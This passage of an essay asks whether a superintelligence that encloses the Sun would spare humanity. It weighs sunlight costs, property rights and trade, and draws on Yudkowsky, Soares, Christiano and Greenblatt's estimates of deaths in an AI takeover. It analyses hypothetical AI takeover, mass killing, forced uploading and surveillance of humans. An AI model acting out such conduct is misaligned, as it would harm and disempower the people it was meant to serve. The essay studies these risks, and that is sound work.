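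Even perfect knowledge of a superintelligence's present motives might not prevent a war. In the two-period example, people attack because they know exactly what it wants. They would have less reason to attack if they knew that it cared enough about them to share its resources after they had lost all power over it, and that it would still care after another thousand upgrades.

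## What it would cost to leave the Earth alone

Stross's post ends before the window closes, an event he described later in his novel *Accelerando* (2005). In the novel, minds descended from people and their software take apart the inner planets to build a Matrioshka brain, and those who want to stay human retreat to Saturn and eventually flee the solar system. Whether a real superintelligence would drive people out depends partly on what it would give up by letting them stay.

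### Diminishing returns

When Leitl remarked that a person's atoms could do more if rearranged, Bradbury replied by outlining where a Matrioshka brain's computing power would come from. Dismantling one planet would provide enough material to capture the Sun's whole output, about 10¹³ times the power available on Earth. Atomic-scale machines could do 10⁵ times as much computing in a thousandth of the space, which adds a factor of 10⁸ and brings the total gain to 10²¹. Dismantling most of the other planets would then add only a factor of 3 or 4, since each extra shell contributes less than the one before. The extra matter could store more memories, but Bradbury wasn't sure that a rational mind would want to keep so many.

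He thought that a superintelligence with 10²¹ times its original capacity would hardly consider what it could gain from re-engineering humans. Even if the Earth blocked a communication laser, the builders could bounce the beam around it, and he guessed that nostalgia would outweigh the slight delay. He couldn't promise this. He wrote that much depended on what share of the brain was uploaded human consciousness and what share was AI that had evolved by itself.

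The figure of 10²¹ is probably too high. If power limits the builders, packing computers more tightly helps only if each operation also uses less energy. But the Earth would add little to the total with any similar figures. It has about 0.2% of the planets' mass, so if all that mass were equally useful and using it raised the total fourfold, the Earth's share would add less than 1%.

Bradbury's argument is weak because it compares the gain with what the superintelligence already has. A millionaire who finds a ten-pound note on his doorstep will usually pick it up. Under the decision rule, even a small *g* is a reason to attack people unless *c* + *v* is larger. By the time a mind commands the Sun's power, *c*, the downside of attacking, may be almost zero, so people's safety would depend mainly on *v*, the value the mind places on them. Bradbury's hope for the Earth rested on nostalgia, which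 is a form of *v*.

### The price of sunlight

In 2024 Yudkowsky made a similar objection to people who expected superintelligent AI to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun but left a gap for us would lose that fraction of the light. Yudkowsky compared the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it.

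The comparison is unfair in some ways. Arnault has given large sums to charity. He would need more than $600 billion to send $77 to everyone alive, whereas the superintelligence would have only one Earth to spare. People would also be asking to keep something they had always had, and a man who refuses to give a stranger $77 may still be unwilling to steal $77 from that stranger.

Yudkowsky was making a narrower point, which these objections don't refute. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but you can't infer what he wants from his wealth. A mind that did want people to live wouldn't need a whole solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Even if crops turned only 1% of the light they received into food, feeding everybody would take about 0.05% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

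He also considered the hope that superintelligences might be easygoing and stop at a few gigawatts of power. Some might, but a company that had built an easygoing AI would then build a more ambitious one because it would be more profitable. Copying creates the same problem for uploads, since the restraint of 999 makes little difference if the thousandth keeps copying itself.

### A hole or a ring

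The Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Builders would probably have to leave a larger gap than that, because the Earth moves. They could keep a whole ring clear. Drescher calculates that a ring as wide as the Earth appears from the Sun, about 0.005 degrees, would take up 4 × 10⁻⁵ of a sphere around the Sun. Or they could make the gap follow the Earth, which she suggests doing by giving the collectors thrusters, so that each can move aside when it is about to block our light.

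Both of her figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and we receive light from every part of its face. At Mercury's distance, the light on its way to us fills a disc about 860,000 kilometres across. A hole or ring there would have to be that wide to let all of it through. A ring of Drescher's width would let through less than 1% of our sunlight. Her figures suit collectors close to the Earth's distance from the Sun, but a swarm there would need nearly seven times the area of one at Mercury's distance.

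| What the builders give up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A moving hole at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| A ring near the Earth's distance | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | $7 million |
| A ring at Mercury's distance | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

A ring is also hard to keep empty. Every orbit around the Sun either lies in the plane of the Earth's orbit or crosses it, so ordinary collectors would keep passing through the ring. Only a collector light enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold it up against the Sun's gravity could stay out of the ring. It could weigh at most about 1.5 grams per square metre, which is over two thousand times lighter than Armstrong and Sandberg's design.

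Each heavier collector could turn edge-on to the Sun for the five hours or so it spent crossing the sunlight bound for Earth, which would make a moving hole without using much fuel. If the builders also had shells beyond the Earth, these could catch most of the light that passed through the hole and missed us, and the loss would fall towards the figure in the table's first row.

The swarm would also heat the Earth. If two thirds of the Sun's output left the collectors as infrared, the Earth would receive its share of that on top of the sunlight through the gap, and would warm by more than thirty degrees. (With no gap, the same heat would offset some of the cold that Drescher expects, but crops can't use infrared to grow.) Builders could block most of the heat with a shield between the Earth and the collectors, using well under a thousandth of Mercury's mass.

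All this would still take only a small part of a star owner's resources, though it is more trouble than the $77 figure implies, and the swarm would need upkeep. Drescher points out that collectors would fail and drift, so an unmaintained swarm would gradually begin to block our light. A superintelligence that lost interest in people after ten thousand years could therefore harm them without deciding to, just by stopping repairs.

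### A very slight concern for people

If sparing people takes so few resources, a superintelligence might do it even if it hardly cared about them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued this in reply to Nate Soares, in the discussion of Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* Both were writing about AI rather than uploaded people.

Christiano thought the main drawback of leaving the Earth alone would be delay. If an AI built industry as fast as possible, the by-products would ruin the climate long before a swarm blocked out the Sun. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. He estimated that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against people would outweigh such a small gain.

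Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more on preserving the environment, and even on honouring gods that most of them doubt exist. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that made it.

Soares replied that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasted as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as making it fully share our values. He also expected a slight concern to go wrong. An AI that cared a little about something like humans might replace us with an improved imitation, just as humans who decided to preserve nature might well remove the suffering of wild animals and end up with something that no longer resembled nature.

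Soares's first answer is less convincing for uploads, because an upload would start with a person's concern for others and would only need to keep a trace of it. His second answer applies to uploads too, because an upload might remember humans fondly and still think they would be better off without ageing, quarrelling or bodies.

A mind could also care slightly about people in more than one way. It might devote a fixed share of its resources to them, as someone who gives away a fixed share of her income gives more as she gets richer. Or it might place a fixed value on them, as someone who values a thing at ten pounds will buy it for five but not for twenty, however rich she is. Christiano's argument works well for the first kind of mind. The second kind would weigh people against what else it could do with the sunlight, which is a great deal in absolute terms. At Armstrong and Sandberg's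 efficiency, the light that reaches the Earth could run nearly sixty trillion uploads at a kilowatt each, or about seven thousand for every person alive. A mind that wanted as many happy uploads as possible would therefore take the light even if it valued each of us as much as a thousand of them.

A mind that respects whoever already exists would not make this exchange. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that people might keep some autonomy because they were there first, even if a superintelligence could create something better. Many humans have a similar preference. They would object to clearing an inhabited island to make room for happier settlers, even though they see no duty to populate an empty one. An upload who kept that attitude could resist Leitl's argument about atoms however large the numbers became.

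Soares shared den Otter's worry that people might create a rival, and thought it would be easier to take them apart than to watch them all forever. Carl Shulman answered that a superintelligence could assign several AI police to each human using little energy compared with what the human already uses. If he is right, dealing with *s* also takes few resources once the mind is powerful enough. It could let people live and still stop them from building rivals, though they would have very little privacy.

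### Impatience and rivals

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) guesses that if AI systems whose aims conflict with their makers' took over, about half of the people then alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and the chance of complete human extinction would be about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the question as very speculative.

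Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care about them itself, or beings elsewhere might pay it to spare them. He tentatively considers payment the more important reason. One reader objected that aliens would have to be sad about the loss of these particular humans and unwilling to accept a trillion other happy beings instead, which is a lot to assume.

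He also sees a roughly 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered to it, or might never act on something it cared about so little. It might also be racing other AIs. Suppose two superintelligences are equally powerful and each doubles its resources every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with a third of their combined resources instead of half. The pause looks trivial from outside, but it could mean defeat for the AI that makes it. The two could agree to pause together if each could check that the other had stopped.

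Most of the remaining deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from the takeover itself, because an AI only a little stronger than humanity might find it safer to kill large numbers of people. John Clark Levin doubts that people would die passively as industry grew around them. He thinks they would fight back, so he expects either fairly few deaths or extinction.

None of these estimates applies directly to Stross's question. Greenblatt explicitly excludes futures in which emulated minds hold a significant share of power. Uploads would probably be more likely than his AI systems to care about people, but no less likely to compete with one another, and under competition a kindness that would otherwise require little sacrifice requires a lot.

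In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are much more certain of extinction than Greenblatt is. The philosopher William MacAskill read the book and was not persuaded. He put the risk of catastrophe from an AI takeover at 1% to 40%, which he considered high but not extreme. He was estimating the chance of a takeover, not the chance that the winner would spare anybody.

### Survival without the Earth

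A superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive might still destroy the Earth. Greenblatt imagines an AI that boils the oceans while people live in shelters, or that scans their brains and runs them as uploads. He ranks the options by the share they would use of all the resources the AI could eventually reach, in this galaxy and others. Preserving the Earth as it is would probably use less than a billionth of those resources. Keeping people in shelters would use even less, and keeping them only as uploads might use around a trillionth.

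Delay accounts for much more of these fractions than lost sunlight does. A mind that cared just enough to give up a trillionth of its resources might find even a month's delay too long. It might then upload everyone, take the planet, and believe it had been kind.

Whether uploading people would be kind depends partly on consent. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection. He also counts a copy that is never run as a death, although he thinks running copies would take so few resources that anyone with a motive to make them would probably run them. If a superintelligence with only slight concern for people kept them just in case some alien civilisation wanted them, it might store the copies without running them. Soares thinks such a sale of stored minds is plausible, but he still regards the destruction of everyone's body as death in the ordinary sense.

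These distinctions matter in practice for Stross's "not-yet-uploaded people". Someone who had meant to upload anyway might lose little if a superintelligence uploaded her sooner than she planned. Someone who had refused because she thought the copy wouldn't be her would lose her life, even if the copy was well looked after.

Some people would accept the loss of humanity for the sake of better minds. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares quote a report that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favouring humans over digital life. They answer that it matters both whether people alive today die and what happens afterwards, and that holding off on building superintelligence would help with both.

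### Owners and trading partners

People might not have to rely on kindness if they had property rights that a superintelligence had to respect. Hanson expected biological investors to grow rich from an economy run by uploads. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises a similar forecast that depends on several conditions, including strong protection of property rights. It also quotes a proposal that governments buy every citizen a varied portfolio of shares at 18, with temporary limits on selling. This would spread the wealth to people who could never have invested, but it would help them only as long as somebody enforced their ownership.

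Uploads would have a reason to enforce property rights, because they would need contracts and titles to deal with one another. If a court let one upload take a pensioner's shares, the others might worry about their own. But people who have not been uploaded are easy to tell apart from uploads, so a law could take property from them alone. Governments have often seized the belongings of foreigners or minorities while still enforcing everybody else's contracts.

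A commenter on Soares's essay asked why Hanson was so confident that property rights would survive, and pointed to the history of colonialism. The colonial powers fought one another constantly but still conquered the people they found. He expected that competing AI systems would likewise cooperate against humans.

Secure ownership of land might not be enough. A farmer's title to her field gives her no claim against somebody who builds solar collectors near Mercury, even if the collectors block her sunlight. To protect her, the law would have to recognise a right to sunlight across a hundred million kilometres of space, preferably before anybody had built much there.

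People could also try to buy their sunlight. Yudkowsky accepts the principle of comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein illustrate with a surgeon and her secretary, but he points out that it doesn't make trade more profitable than taking what the weaker party lives on. Suppose people use the Earth's sunlight to produce goods worth 1 to a superintelligence, which could use the same light to produce goods worth 100. It could gain at most 1 by trading with them, but 100 by taking the light. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner.

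Trade might protect people until a superintelligence can use their land and sunlight much better than they can. It can probably do so by the time it is building swarms around the Sun. Property rights could last longer, because a court can uphold a claim even when the court gains nothing by it. Those rights would still depend on what the strongest minds wanted the courts to do.

### Why the stars still shine

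Bradbury had another reason to think that superintelligences might hold back. The galaxy is old enough for other civilisations to have built Matrioshka brains long ago. A star inside one would look dark, or glow only faintly with waste heat, but the sky is full of ordinary stars. He connected this with diminishing returns, since older minds may have existed and found that taking everything wasn't worth the effort.

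One simpler explanation is that civilisations are so rare that none has come near us, in which case we can't learn how superintelligences behave by looking at the sky. Armstrong and Sandberg's work makes this explanation more likely, since the easier it is for a civilisation to spread, the stranger it is that none has arrived.

The observation is also biased, because if a civilisation that consumed stars had reached the Sun before humans evolved, nobody would be here to make it. However common such civilisations are, every observer lives somewhere they haven't reached yet. We also might not get much warning. A civilisation that set out from a thousand light years away and travelled at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about ten years after the first light from its departure.

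In Bradbury's account, capturing a star's whole output multiplies power by 10¹³, and the returns shrink only afterwards, when the builders turn to the remaining planets. Diminishing returns could therefore explain why a superintelligence left Neptune alone, but not why it left its star uncovered.

The argument is stronger when applied to other stars. A mind that already has one star's power might gain little from a second, because messages between them would take years. On that view, every old civilisation has darkened one star and left the rest, and we would hardly notice a few missing from a hundred billion. But each would have darkened its own star, so an uploaded superintelligence would start with the Sun.
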